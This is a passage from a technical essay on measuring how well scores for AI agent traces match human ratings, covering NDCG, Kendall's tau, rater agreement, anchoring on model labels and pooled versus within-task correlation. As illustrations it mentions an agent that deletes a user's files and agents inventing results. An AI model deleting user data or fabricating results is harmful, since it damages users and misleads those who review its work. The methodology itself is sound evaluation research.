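| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

NDCG can still be useful for long lists. The same paper also proved that, under mild conditions, if two ranking methods differ substantially, NDCG almost always scores the same one higher once the list is long enough, even though the gap between their scores shrinks. In a test on 40 search queries with up to 5,000 documents each, two trained ranking models and a random one had very similar NDCG values, but NDCG still separated them well.

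A discount that falls much faster than 1/i does worse because its weights add up to a finite total. The first few items then decide the result however long the list is, and chance strongly affects which items those are. With a discount of 2^(−i), the random ranking in the same test scored about as well as the trained models.

Cutting the list off at a fixed share of its length works better. If k is a fifth of the list's length and at least a fifth of all traces pass, NDCG@k approaches the pass rate within the top fifth as the list grows. This makes it easy to interpret and gives different scores different limits.

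People usually compare only a handful of attempts per task when evaluating agents, so the theorem rarely matters. It matters more when researchers pool the traces from all tasks into one long list. Even with short lists, researchers can't compare NDCG values from eight traces per task with values from 64 unless they remove the baseline from both.

### Ratings as amounts

Tau uses only the order of the ratings, while NDCG adds up gains computed from their values, so it depends on assumptions about how much better a 4 is than a 3. With gains of 2^rating − 1, a trace rated 4 has a larger gain than two traces rated 3 combined, and the same gain as five traces rated 2. Raters may not have intended these ratios.

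Relabelling the scale also changes the result, even if the raters' opinions stay the same. The next table shows the results for the six traces when the gain is the plain rating, and when the scale runs from 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 4.

| Gain | P | Q | Random order | Reversed order | P, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^rating − 1, scale 0–4 | 0.880 | 0.999 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Rating, scale 0–4 | 0.957 | 0.996 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
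| Rating, scale 1–5 | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Adding 1 to every rating raises P from 0.957 to 0.969, although the score is no better. The correction for chance removes this problem, since adding a constant to every gain raises the score's sum, the random sum and the ideal sum by the same amount. The corrected value still depends on the spacing of the gains, so P is halfway from random to perfect under one choice of gain and three quarters of the way under another.

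The choice of gain can also decide which of two scores comes out ahead. A third score, R, puts A first and then reverses all the others (A, F, E, D, C, B), which gives it a tau-b of −0.28. With gains of 2^rating − 1, R has an NDCG of 0.894 and beats P's 0.880, although P's only error is swapping the best trace with one of the next two. With plain ratings as gains, P is far ahead, at 0.957 to R's 0.878. Neither result is wrong. The exponential gain suits a developer who will use only one trace, and R ranks the best one first.

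Järvelin and Kekäläinen call the choice of gain values "inherently quite arbitrary". They compared five search systems on 20 topics, averaging NDCG over the first 200 places. When every relevant document had a gain of 1, systems D and E scored almost the same, 0.335 and 0.331, and none of the differences between the five systems was statistically significant. When marginal, fairly relevant and highly relevant documents had gains of 1, 10 and 100, D scored 0.279 and E scored 0.247, D's lead over system A was significant, and the bottom two systems swapped places. They recommend choosing gains that fit a realistic use, or trying several sets to see whether the conclusion holds.

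Some papers have no ratings, so they compute gains from ranks. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this to compare two rankings of six reward models, one by benchmark accuracy and one by how well the models worked in practice. The best model in practice has a gain of 2⁶ − 1 = 63, and the others have 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The best model alone accounts for two thirds of the ideal sum, so any ranking that puts it first has an NDCG of at least 0.90, however it orders the other five. A random order averages 0.70, and a reversed one gets 0.50.

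For best-of-n selection, Ma and colleagues report an NDCG of 0.918 and a Spearman's rho of 0.257 on the same rankings. The benchmark ranked the best model first but the second-best model last. A reader who saw only the NDCG would think the rankings agreed much more closely than they did.

Linear gains from ranks are less extreme, but random orders score higher with them. The corrected version of Wen, Lou and colleagues' formula gives five responses gains of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a random order of those responses has an average NDCG of 0.81.

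### Tied scores and missing ratings

Ties in the human ratings are not a problem for NDCG. B and C have the same gain, so swapping them doesn't change the score. Ties in the trace score are harder to handle, because NDCG depends on each trace's position. In *Computing Information Retrieval Performance Measures Efficiently in the Presence of Tied Scores*, McSherry and Najork (2008) point out that tied scores allow several orderings, which can give different values, and they adapt NDCG and five other measures to handle ties.

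The fair NDCG for a ranking with ties is the average over all the orderings that the ties allow. We can compute it without listing the orderings by giving each tied trace the average gain of its group and then applying the discounts as usual. If a judge gives A and B the same top grade and orders the rest correctly, A and B each have a gain of 11, and the NDCG is 0.940, midway between the values for the two possible orders.

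NDCG can be badly wrong if the software breaks ties by the order of the data file. Suppose a judge gives all six traces the same grade. Its NDCG should be 0.74, the random baseline. With this software, the judge gets a perfect 1 if the file lists the traces from best to worst, and 0.54 if it lists them from worst to best.

Ties are a real risk with LLM judges, which often repeat the same few grades. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 graded four answers per prompt and gave the top grade to more than one answer on 99% of prompts. NDCG@1 would then depend almost entirely on how the software broke the ties.

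People may also have rated only some of the traces. Giving the unrated ones a gain of zero would lower a score's NDCG for ranking them highly, even if they are excellent. De Brouwer and colleagues face the same problem with genes that an experiment didn't test. They take the first k places, remove the untested genes and close the gaps. Their ideal sum still covers k places, though, so a score can get a low NDCG just because most of its top k traces lack ratings.

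### When the top is what matters

Weighting the top makes sense when people will use only the top of the list. The clearest case is best-of-n selection, where Q is better than P. But best-of-n selection keeps only one trace, so the order from second place down has no effect, and recovery or NDCG@1 suits it better than NDCG over the full list. Full-list NDCG fits better when a person reads down the ranking and may stop at any point, as with search results.

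NDCG is less obviously suited to filtering training data. If a filter keeps the top fifth of traces and the model trains on all of them equally, the order within that fifth doesn't matter. The average rating of the kept traces is a simpler measure that needs no discount by rank.

NDCG is the wrong metric for checking whether a score identifies the worst traces. Suppose that F has a rating of 0 because the agent deleted a user's files, and a safety reviewer reads only the lowest-scored trace of each task. With score Q, the reviewer would read E instead of F. Q's NDCG is still 0.999, so the metric barely reflects this error.

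One can fix this by sorting the list from lowest score to highest and having the gain measure how bad a trace is. With gains of 2^(4 − rating) − 1, F has a gain of 15 and A has a gain of 0. P now gets an NDCG of 0.999 and Q gets 0.864, which reverses their earlier order.

A related option is to give harmful traces a negative gain. De Brouwer and colleagues do this for genes with the opposite effect to the one the model was asked to find, so ranking such a gene near the top lowers the total. This would suit a developer who worries that best-of-n selection will pick an unsafe trace. It wouldn't help the reviewer much, because positions near the bottom still have the smallest weights.

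Reinforcement learning often uses every trace the agent produces. Many methods sample several attempts at a task, then make the high-scoring ones more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. If the scores don't separate bad traces from terrible ones, the agent learns something false, even if the best attempt always scores highest. Score R would be harmful here because it gives F, the worst trace, a higher score than the four in the middle. For this use, a measure that covers the whole list, such as tau, seems a better guide than NDCG.

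### Weighted tau and rank-biased overlap

Two other measures give extra weight to the top without turning ratings into amounts. Weighted tau keeps the pair counting of Kendall's tau but gives each pair a weight. In the version that Ma and colleagues use, the weight of a pair is

w = 1 / (place of the first item + place of the second item)

so the pair in places 1 and 2 has a weight of 1/3, and the pair in places 5 and 6 has a weight of 1/11. If C_w and D_w are the total weights of the concordant and discordant pairs, then without ties

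weighted tau = (C_w − D_w) / (C_w + D_w).

If we take the places from the human order and leave out the tied pair B and C, P gets 0.70 and Q gets 0.92. As with ordinary tau, a random order averages 0 and a reversed order gets −1.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the tops of two lists at every depth. At depth d, the overlap A_d is the share of the first d items that the two lists have in common. RBO is a weighted sum of these shares:

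RBO = (1 − p) × Σ p^(d − 1) × A_d

The parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a reader who has reached one item goes on to the next. Ma and colleagues use p = 0.8, so a reader looks at five items on average.

RBO was designed for lists that may go on indefinitely, so its weights add up to 1 only over an infinite list. With six items and p = 0.8, they add up to 1 − 0.8⁶ = 0.74. Two identical rankings of six items would therefore score 0.74 under the formula that Ma and colleagues print, which makes their RBO values look lower than they should. Dividing by 0.74 would bring the maximum back to 1. Before that correction, a random order of six items scores 0.35 on average, not 0.

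The last table compares the measures. RBO needs a strict order, so B comes before C in the human ranking. NDCG uses gains of 2^rating − 1.

| Order | tau-b | Weighted tau | RBO (maximum 0.74) | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: best two traces swapped | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.880 |
| Q: worst two traces swapped | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.999 |
| R: best trace first, the rest reversed | −0.28 | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.894 |
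| Random, on average | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Fully reversed | −0.97 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.54 |

All three top-weighted measures put Q ahead of P, but they differ on R. Weighted tau scores R no better than chance, while NDCG puts it above P. For complete rankings where only the order is meaningful, such as a ranking of reward models, weighted tau is probably the safest of the three because its zero has a fixed meaning. RBO is more useful for comparing two shortlists that don't contain the same items, which neither tau nor weighted tau can do. NDCG needs ratings where the size of the gaps is meaningful, and it should be reported with its random baseline, gain formula and rule for ties.

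## Human ratings as the reference: what raters judge and how far they agree

A second person would give some of traces A to F different ratings from the ones used so far (4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0), and the first person might too if the question were worded differently. Tau and NDCG measure only how well a score matches the ratings it is compared with, so a sound comparison has to consider how those ratings came about.

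### What raters judge

"Quality" can mean several things. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked people two questions about each web-browsing trace: whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and how well the agent worked given the circumstances. An agent that finds the right product but then hits a login wall fails on the first question but can get full credit on the second. If raters score only "overall quality", each rater has to decide how to combine the two.

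Raters need rules even for deciding whether an agent succeeded. Rosset and colleagues assume that most users wouldn't mind if they asked for a table through the booking site Resy and the agent booked it through OpenTable, but would mind if the agent added a warranty they hadn't requested. Using these rules, their expert rejected 8 of 30 runs that annotators for another collection, AgentRewardBench, had labelled successful.

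Raters agree much more on some questions than on others. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), three experts rated answers about code repositories. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.84 for correctness but only 0.32 for clarity. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people judged the safety of 216 computer-use traces against case-specific criteria and agreed on 97.2%. Raters can answer a narrow question with explicit criteria more consistently, but their answers cover less of what "quality" usually means.

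With a graded scale, raters need to read each trace only once, but some raters are stricter than others. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four people graded chatbot replies, and one gave an average grade of 2.47 while the others averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. If different people grade different attempts at one task, some attempts will rank lower only because they went to a strict rater. Pairwise choices avoid this problem. Having the same person grade every trace of a task also avoids it, because shifting all the grades by the same amount doesn't change their order.

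Traces also take expertise and time to read. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science looked for the causes of failed runs, typically spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. At 35 minutes per trace, having three people each rate eight attempts at each of 100 tasks would take 1,400 hours in total. Crowd workers would be cheaper, but many would struggle to follow a long debugging session.

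Raters can judge the whole trace or each step. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for labelling steps, gives an example in which a team of agents had to identify an actor. The final answer was right, so a rater judging the whole trace would mark the run a success. But the steps included eight wasted search cycles and a check in which one agent reasoned that the man was a software engineer, then confirmed that he was an actor.

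Step labels can't simply be averaged into a rating of the trace, though. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labelled 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also counts as harmful until the agent corrects it. The smallest of the five models had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of helpful steps, because it often gave up early on hard tasks. Averaging over steps would therefore have raised its score for giving up early.

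Researchers also have to decide what raters may see. Zhang and colleagues told annotators that each run had failed, which makes sense when annotators are looking for the cause. But when they are rating quality, knowing the outcome could bias their ratings towards it. A trace score that only predicts success would then seem to track quality. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) notes that clinical trials settle in advance what the person assessing an outcome may know, and studies that rate traces should do the same.

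### Agreement statistics and near misses

Percent agreement is the share of items that two raters label identically. It is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance. If two raters each call 90% of traces acceptable and choose them at random, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of 0.50 if chance agreement is 82%, but 0.82 if chance agreement is 50%, as it is when raters use two labels equally often. Huang and colleagues report 91% agreement and a kappa of 0.82 for 22 answers, but their two annotators were language models, so these figures don't measure how well people agree.

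Cohen's kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 0 against a 4. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses by penalising each disagreement according to its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The penalty is the gap between the two ratings in the linear version and the square of the gap in the quadratic version. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form:

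alpha = 1 − (average disagreement within a trace) / (average disagreement between any two ratings)

Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. Its nominal version counts all disagreements equally. Its interval version weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the two ratings, and its ordinal version measures the distance between two grades by how many ratings lie between them.

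For example, suppose two more people rate traces A to F. The second rater gives 4, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 0, which differs from the first rater's scores by one point each on B and E. The third gives 4, 2, 3, 2, 4 and 0, which differs from the first rater's scores by one point on B and three on E.

| Agreement with the first rater | Second rater | Third rater |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 67% | 67% |
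| Cohen's kappa | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Weighted kappa, linear | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal | 0.91 | 0.51 |

The measures in the first two rows treat mild and serious disagreements the same, so graded ratings need one of the other three. Fleiss' kappa, a common choice for three or more raters, has the same weakness as Cohen's. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three people scored a chatbot from 0 to 2 and often split between 1 and 2, so the paper reports ordinal alpha alongside Fleiss' kappa.

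*Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) follows Krippendorff's convention, which treats an alpha of at least 0.80 as reliable and 0.67 to 0.79 as tentative. But alpha also depends on how much the items differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, four of the chatbots stayed at the lowest grade throughout. Alpha was slightly negative for them, even though the raters agreed about them more than about any other chatbots. The same could happen with eight nearly identical attempts at one task.

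### How far people agree about traces

The next table lists figures for agent traces, including those from *LocalLSTC* (2026), in which two researchers checked 185 computer-use traces for control failures such as loops.

| Source | What raters decided | Agreement | Model output that raters saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Whether the trace was safe, unsafe or a failed run | 97.2% | None |
| Fan and colleagues | Whether each step was helpful, neutral or harmful | 89.1%, kappa 0.77 | Labels from three models |
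| *LocalLSTC* | Whether the trace had any control failure | 87.6%, kappa 0.75 | None |
| *LocalLSTC* | Which control failures it had | 63.2% | None |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether the task was done | 79.6%, kappa 0.57 | Criteria without scores |
| Rosset and colleagues | Whether the agent worked well, yes or no | 72.8%, kappa 0.45 | Criteria without scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which role in the agent team caused the failure | 66.1% | Neutral summaries |
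| Zhang and colleagues | Which exact step introduced the decisive error | 40.3% | Neutral summaries |

None of these is a rating of overall quality. The closest is a graded score from 0 to 1 that Rosset and colleagues also collected for how well the agent carried out the task. Two people's scores differed by 0.21 on average and had a Pearson's r of 0.62.

The percentages aren't directly comparable because chance agreement differs between the tasks. Fan and colleagues' kappa implies that their annotators would have agreed on about 53% of steps by chance. Traces in *LongRCA Bench* averaged 156 steps, so two people choosing a step at random would almost never pick the same one. Agreement of 40.3% is therefore far above chance, but still too low to rely on one person's answer.

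Of the 185 pairs of annotations in *LongRCA Bench* that chose different steps, only 31 were within five steps of each other. The two annotators chose the same step in 59.0% of the pairs where they blamed the same role and in 3.8% of the others. They seem to have often disagreed about what had gone wrong, not just about when it started.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether these disagreements affected their conclusions. For each of the 294 traces with several annotations, they picked one person's answer at random, then used these answers to score six automatic methods for finding the decisive error. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the same method had the highest exact-step accuracy every time, usually by 3.1 to 8.8 percentage points. Researchers can therefore still identify the best method from unreliable labels if its lead is large enough.

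### Raters who see a model's answer first

Traces take a long time to read, so some researchers give raters a model's answer to start from. Raters may then anchor on it, shifting their own answers towards the model's.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured how seeing GPT-4's suggested labels affects human labelling. In a pre-registered experiment, 410 crowd workers labelled themes in quotes from community conversations. Without suggestions, the majority vote of five workers matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. When workers saw those labels first, it matched 81–87%. GPT-4's F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels were the same. All five workers agreed with a GPT-4 label 8% of the time without suggestions and 38% when the screen highlighted the label in advance.

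Showing raters the model's suggestions can make the model look more accurate and the raters more reliable, so high agreement between raters doesn't rule out anchoring. Experts reading traces may resist suggestions better than crowd workers labelling subjective themes, but they also have more reason to accept them as a shortcut.

Fan and colleagues gave annotators the official solutions and labels from three models, because pilot studies had shown that people found some tasks confusing. They told annotators to check every step themselves. The annotators' final labels matched each model's labels on only 66.9–72.1% of steps, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign of independent judgment.

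This argument is weak because it lacks a baseline. If people working alone would have matched the models on 55% of steps, then 70% would indicate strong anchoring. Annotators may also have copied the models only on the hard steps. Suppose they judged 80% of the steps themselves and matched a model on 65% of those, but relied on the model for the remaining steps and matched it on 90% of those. Overall agreement would be 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 90% = 70%, even though the model had largely decided a fifth of the labels.

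Using three models helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) found that language models agreed with each other more than with human labels on a set of text-labelling tasks. An annotator who sees three models agree may mistake a shared bias for strong evidence.

Fan and colleagues have better evidence from a second test, in which a separate group labelled 100 of the traces without seeing any model labels and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps. If chance agreement was again about 53%, kappa was roughly 0.66, compared with 0.77 between annotators who had the suggestions. The gap could come from anchoring or from the change of annotators. Either way, annotators seem to reach most of the original labels without the models' help. Comparing the second group's labels with those of the three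 models would supply the missing baseline.

Rosset and colleagues tested for anchoring by asking the same raters about each trace twice. Raters first judged the trace with access to the automatic judge's list of criteria but not its verdict. They then saw its verdict and reasoning and said whether they agreed. Kappa between the judge and the raters rose from 0.39 to 0.63, and the raters changed 16.6% of their verdicts on success.

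Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, after the judge pointed out a problem the rater had missed. Some were probably real corrections, since a rater can recheck the screenshot, but the study design can't distinguish correction from deference to the judge. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, citing a kappa of 0.58 between judge and people and 0.53–0.57 between people. Against the blind labels alone, the judge's kappa was 0.39, while two people working blind reached 0.57.

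In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels for failed coding runs, including the step of the decisive error. Two people then reviewed each trace and finalised the labels, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94. This agreement looks far better than the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench*, where annotators had no draft, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Zhao and colleagues' failed traces averaged only 42 steps. Two people who start from the same draft will also tend to agree even where the draft is wrong.

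In *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), reviewers looked for hallucinations, such as invented results, in 225 traces of agents doing industrial maintenance tasks. The review was meant to be blind, but the file for each trace included the LLM judge's verdict, which reviewers were supposed to ignore at first. The reported kappa of 0.456 measures agreement between the judge and a human reviewer, although the paper also calls it inter-annotator agreement. For references to things that never happened, kappa was only 0.176. Badave and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity that would divide human reviewers too, but they don't report how often two people agreed, so the judge may just be bad at spotting these errors.

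The simplest remedy is to hide model output until raters have recorded a first judgment, as *WhoSaidIt* (2026) does for text labels. If raters may then revise their answers, researchers should keep both versions. *Annotrace* lets a model answer before the person does, but it records whether the model or a person produced each answer, so researchers can at least count how many of the model's labels people left unchanged.

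### The rater ceiling

If raters disagree, even a perfect trace score can't match any one of them exactly. Classical test theory, a branch of psychology that deals with measurement error, shows how much this disagreement lowers the correlation between trace scores and human ratings.

Treat each rating as the sum of two parts, T and E. T is the average rating that the trace would get from an endless supply of similar raters, and E is one rater's deviation from it. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from T:

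reliability = variance of T / variance of the rating

If the deviations are unrelated to the trace score, they add nothing to the covariance between score and rating. They do increase the spread of the ratings, and a correlation is the covariance divided by both spreads. The correlation with the ratings is therefore smaller than the correlation with T by the ratio of the standard deviation of T to that of the rating, which is the square root of the reliability:

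observed correlation = true correlation × √reliability

A perfect score has a true correlation of 1, so its observed correlation with the ratings is √reliability, which is the rater ceiling. If the reliability is 0.64, the ceiling is 0.80. A trace score with an observed correlation of 0.57 then has an estimated true correlation of 0.57 / 0.80, or about 0.71.

The correlation between two independent raters of the same kind estimates the reliability of their ratings. If two people correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is therefore 0.80. The ceiling is higher than their correlation because both people's ratings contain errors, while a perfect score would have none. Being "as good as a second human rater" is thus a lower bar than the ceiling, and a trace score can pass it without being especially good.

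*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) shows a similar pattern in 14 text-labelling studies. In the seven studies where people agreed most, human agreement averaged an alpha of 0.61, and all but one of the language models agreed with people at 0.47 to 0.64. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28, and the same models reached 0.29 to 0.44. The models agreed less with people in these studies, but still slightly more than a second person would have. Without the human figures, a reader might blame the models for the whole drop.

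Averaging several raters' scores raises the ceiling because their errors partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one rating. The table starts from r = 0.64.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
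| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Adding a second rater raises the ceiling on correlation with human ratings more than adding any later one, and additional raters help more when single ratings are less reliable. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single ratings of interpretive text had reliabilities of about 0.49 to 0.55, which puts the ceiling for one rater between 0.70 and 0.74. Two papers could report different correlations for the same trace score just because one averaged more raters.

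Averaging can't remove errors that raters share. If all raters prefer tidy-looking traces, or all saw the same model's suggestion, that bias becomes part of T, and the formula counts it as true quality. The correction is also uncertain in small samples and can give impossible values. With a reliability of 0.64, an observed correlation of 0.85 would correct to 1.06.

The formula is exact for Pearson's r if the deviations are unrelated to T and to the score. It is only a guide for Kendall's tau because tau doesn't depend on covariances. A rating error changes tau only if it reverses a pair or creates or breaks a tie, so the effect depends on how close together the traces' ratings are.

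The earlier bell-curve conversion, tau = (2/π) arcsin(r), gives a rough correction for tau. The ceiling of 0.80 for Pearson's r becomes a tau of 0.59, so even a perfect score would order only about 80% of pairs the way a single rater does. An observed tau of 0.39 corresponds to an r of 0.57. Dividing that by 0.80 gives a corrected r of 0.71, which converts back to a tau of about 0.50. Dividing 0.39 by 0.59 directly would give 0.66, which is much too high. NDCG has no similarly simple correction, but researchers can score one rater's ranking against another's ratings to see what NDCG a second person gets.

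Reliability also depends on which traces are in the sample. Suppose 64% of the variance in ratings in a pooled set is real and 36% is error, but half of the real variance comes from differences in task difficulty. Among attempts at the same task, reliability is then only 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.36) = 0.47, and the ceiling falls from 0.80 to 0.69.

In Rosset and colleagues' graded scores, the correlation between raters is 0.62. This implies a ceiling of 0.79 on a trace score's correlation with one rater, and 0.87 with the average of two. But the raters scored runs on 103 different tasks, so their correlation mostly reflects how well people can tell a good run on one task from a bad run on another. Best-of-n selection requires comparing several attempts at the same task, and the ceiling there is probably lower.

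## Designing the comparison: grouping, confounders and sample size

How well raters agree depends on whether they compare attempts at one task or runs on different tasks. The correlation between a trace score and human ratings also depends on this choice, often much more strongly. Researchers therefore have to decide which traces to compare with each other before they can interpret a tau or an NDCG.

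### Within-task, pooled and system-level correlation

Suppose several agents attempt the same set of tasks, and every trace has a score and a human rating. There are three common ways to compare them:

- Within-task correlation is the agreement among traces of the same task, averaged over tasks.
- Pooled correlation is the agreement over the traces of all tasks in one long list.
- System-level correlation compares two rankings of agents, one by average score and one by average human rating.

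Comparing traces across all tasks and comparing them within each task can give opposite answers. Suppose there are ten tasks, ranging from very easy to very hard, with three traces each. People rate every trace of an easier task above every trace of a harder one. The trace score also puts the tasks in that order, but it reverses the human order within each task.

The 30 traces make 435 pairs. The score correctly orders all 405 pairs whose traces come from different tasks, but gets all 30 same-task pairs wrong.

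pooled tau = (405 − 30) / 435 = 0.86

within-task tau = (0 − 3) / 3 = −1 for every task

A developer who used this score for best-of-n selection would keep the worst attempt at every task, despite a pooled tau that looks excellent.

Pooling hides the problem because few of the pairs come from the same task. With T tasks and m traces per task, the share of same-task pairs is (m − 1)/(Tm − 1), which is 7% here and under 1% for 100 tasks with eight traces each. A score that ignored the traces and used only an estimate of each task's difficulty, giving all three attempts the same number, would still have a pooled tau-b of 0.96.

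In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a translation metric that uses only the source sentence, not the translation. On Chinese–English data from WMT's 2023 contest, it ranked fourth by pooled Pearson correlation, ahead of GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge based on GPT-4. When they compared only translations of the same sentence, the source-only metric fell to joint last and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first. The source-only metric still ranked third when they computed the correlation separately for each translation system, because each system's translations came from different sentences.

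*Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to pool, though. It compared 12 ways of measuring agreement on 30 sets of human ratings. Pooled Pearson correlation most clearly separated the 32 metrics tested, and it ranked them most consistently when the data was split in half. But a measure that rewards guessing the difficulty would also give consistent rankings, so whether pooling is right still depends on what the score is for.

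| Use of the score | What it has to put in order | Figure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | One agent's attempts at one task | Within-task |
| Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at a task | One agent's attempts at one task | Within-task |
| Filtering training data with one cutoff for all tasks | Traces of different tasks | Pooled, with within-task beside it |
| Finding the worst traces for human review | Traces of different tasks | Pooled |
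| Comparing agents or versions of an agent | Averages over many traces | System-level |

For the first two uses, the traces should also come from a single agent. If strong and weak agents both attempted the task, a score can have a high within-task correlation just because it differs between agents, which doesn't help rank traces from one agent. Wang and colleagues hold the task and environment fixed within each pair, which removes task difficulty as a confounder but not agent identity.

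A high system-level correlation is weak evidence that a score is accurate on single traces, because averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose a score ranks the better of two agents higher on 56% of tasks. If its errors are independent and roughly normal, its average over 100 tasks will be higher for the better agent about 93% of the time. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) cites the same pattern for text metrics, which match human judgments more closely for systems than for single sentences.

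System-level figures are also computed from very few items. Eight agents make only 28 pairs, and their human ranking may be unstable. In *Better than Random*, Ruan, Pu and colleagues (2024) drew five random subsets from each of 16 collections of human ratings. In 87.5% of the collections, the ranking of the systems changed between subsets.

### Success and length as confounders

Raters usually prefer a trace that succeeded to one that failed, so a score that detects only success will correlate with their ratings.

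Suppose that traces A, B and C from the earlier example passed, and D, E and F failed. The pass/fail label puts nine of the 14 untied pairs in the right order and ties the other five. Its tau-b is 9 / √(9 × 14) = 0.80, barely below the 0.83 of scores P and Q. Counting each tie as half correct widens the gap, with the label at 82% of pairs and P and Q at 93%. Here, the test result alone is enough to reach an impressive-sounding tau-b of 0.80.

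Length is another superficial cue that an evaluator might reward. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) analysed 56 traces and found that success correlated negatively with the number of steps (about −0.36) and the number of tokens (about −0.39). The paper concludes that its automatic evaluator doesn't reward long or complicated runs. The correlations don't establish this, because hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025) treats trace length as a reflection of task complexity for this reason. An evaluator that favours long traces could still show a negative correlation when the tasks are pooled.

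Training can make scores depend on such a cue. Perrella and colleagues found that XCOMET-Ensemble, a leading translation metric, almost never scored translations longer than 400 characters above 0.9, although people rated many of them perfect or nearly perfect. Longer translations contain more errors on average, so this pattern could raise the metric's pooled correlation while making its scores wrong for individual translations.

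A study of trace scores should therefore report how well some trivial baselines do on the same traces:

- The number of steps or tokens, with the direction (shorter or longer is better) chosen on other data.
- The pass/fail label.
- The two combined. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) has a ready-made formula, which gives 1 for success within three steps, falling to 0.25 for success after 16 or more. Failure gets −0.5 after at least ten steps and −0.75 before that.
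- For pooled figures, the pass rate of the task's other traces, as a stand-in for difficulty.

WMT's 2024 contest set a precedent for this by including three deliberately handicapped metrics, described by DiIanni and Deutsch, that any serious metric should beat.

### Partial tau

Partial tau tries to remove the effect of a third variable by calculation. If s is the trace score, h the human rating and z success, then

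partial tau = (τ_sh − τ_sz × τ_hz) / √((1 − τ_sz²) × (1 − τ_hz²)).

Suppose the score has a tau of 0.40 with the human ratings and 0.60 with success, and the ratings have a tau of 0.50 with success. The partial tau between score and ratings, controlling for success, is (0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.14. This value does not by itself show a link between score and ratings that success doesn't explain.

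That reading is probably wrong. Agresti (1977), in *Considerations in Measuring Partial Association for Ordinal Categorical Data*, showed that partial tau generally stays above zero even when the third variable explains the whole association. Suppose success is a graded quantity, all three variables are jointly normal, and the score is related to the ratings only through success. The taus of 0.60 and 0.50 then convert to Pearson correlations of 0.81 and 0.71. Their product is 0.57, which converts back to a tau of 0.39 between score and ratings, for a partial tau of 0.13. The observed 0.14 is therefore very close to what a noisy success detector would get. Collecting more traces wouldn't help, because the problem is in the formula.

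Partial tau has smaller problems too. If success is just pass or fail, the two taus that involve success depend on the pass rate, so partial tau does too. The SAS software manual *The CORR Procedure* gives no p-values for partial tau-b because the coefficient's sampling distribution is unknown. Nelson and Yang (1988) found in *Some properties of Kendall's partial rank correlation coefficient* that recomputing the coefficient with observations left out can approximate the distribution, but they also give examples where the coefficient itself is hard to interpret.

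### Comparing passes with passes

A clearer check is to stratify by success, comparing passing traces only with passing traces of the same task, and failing traces only with failing ones. A score based only on the test result can't order any of these pairs. For P and Q, five untied pairs remain, and each score orders four of them correctly, so gamma is 0.6 for both.

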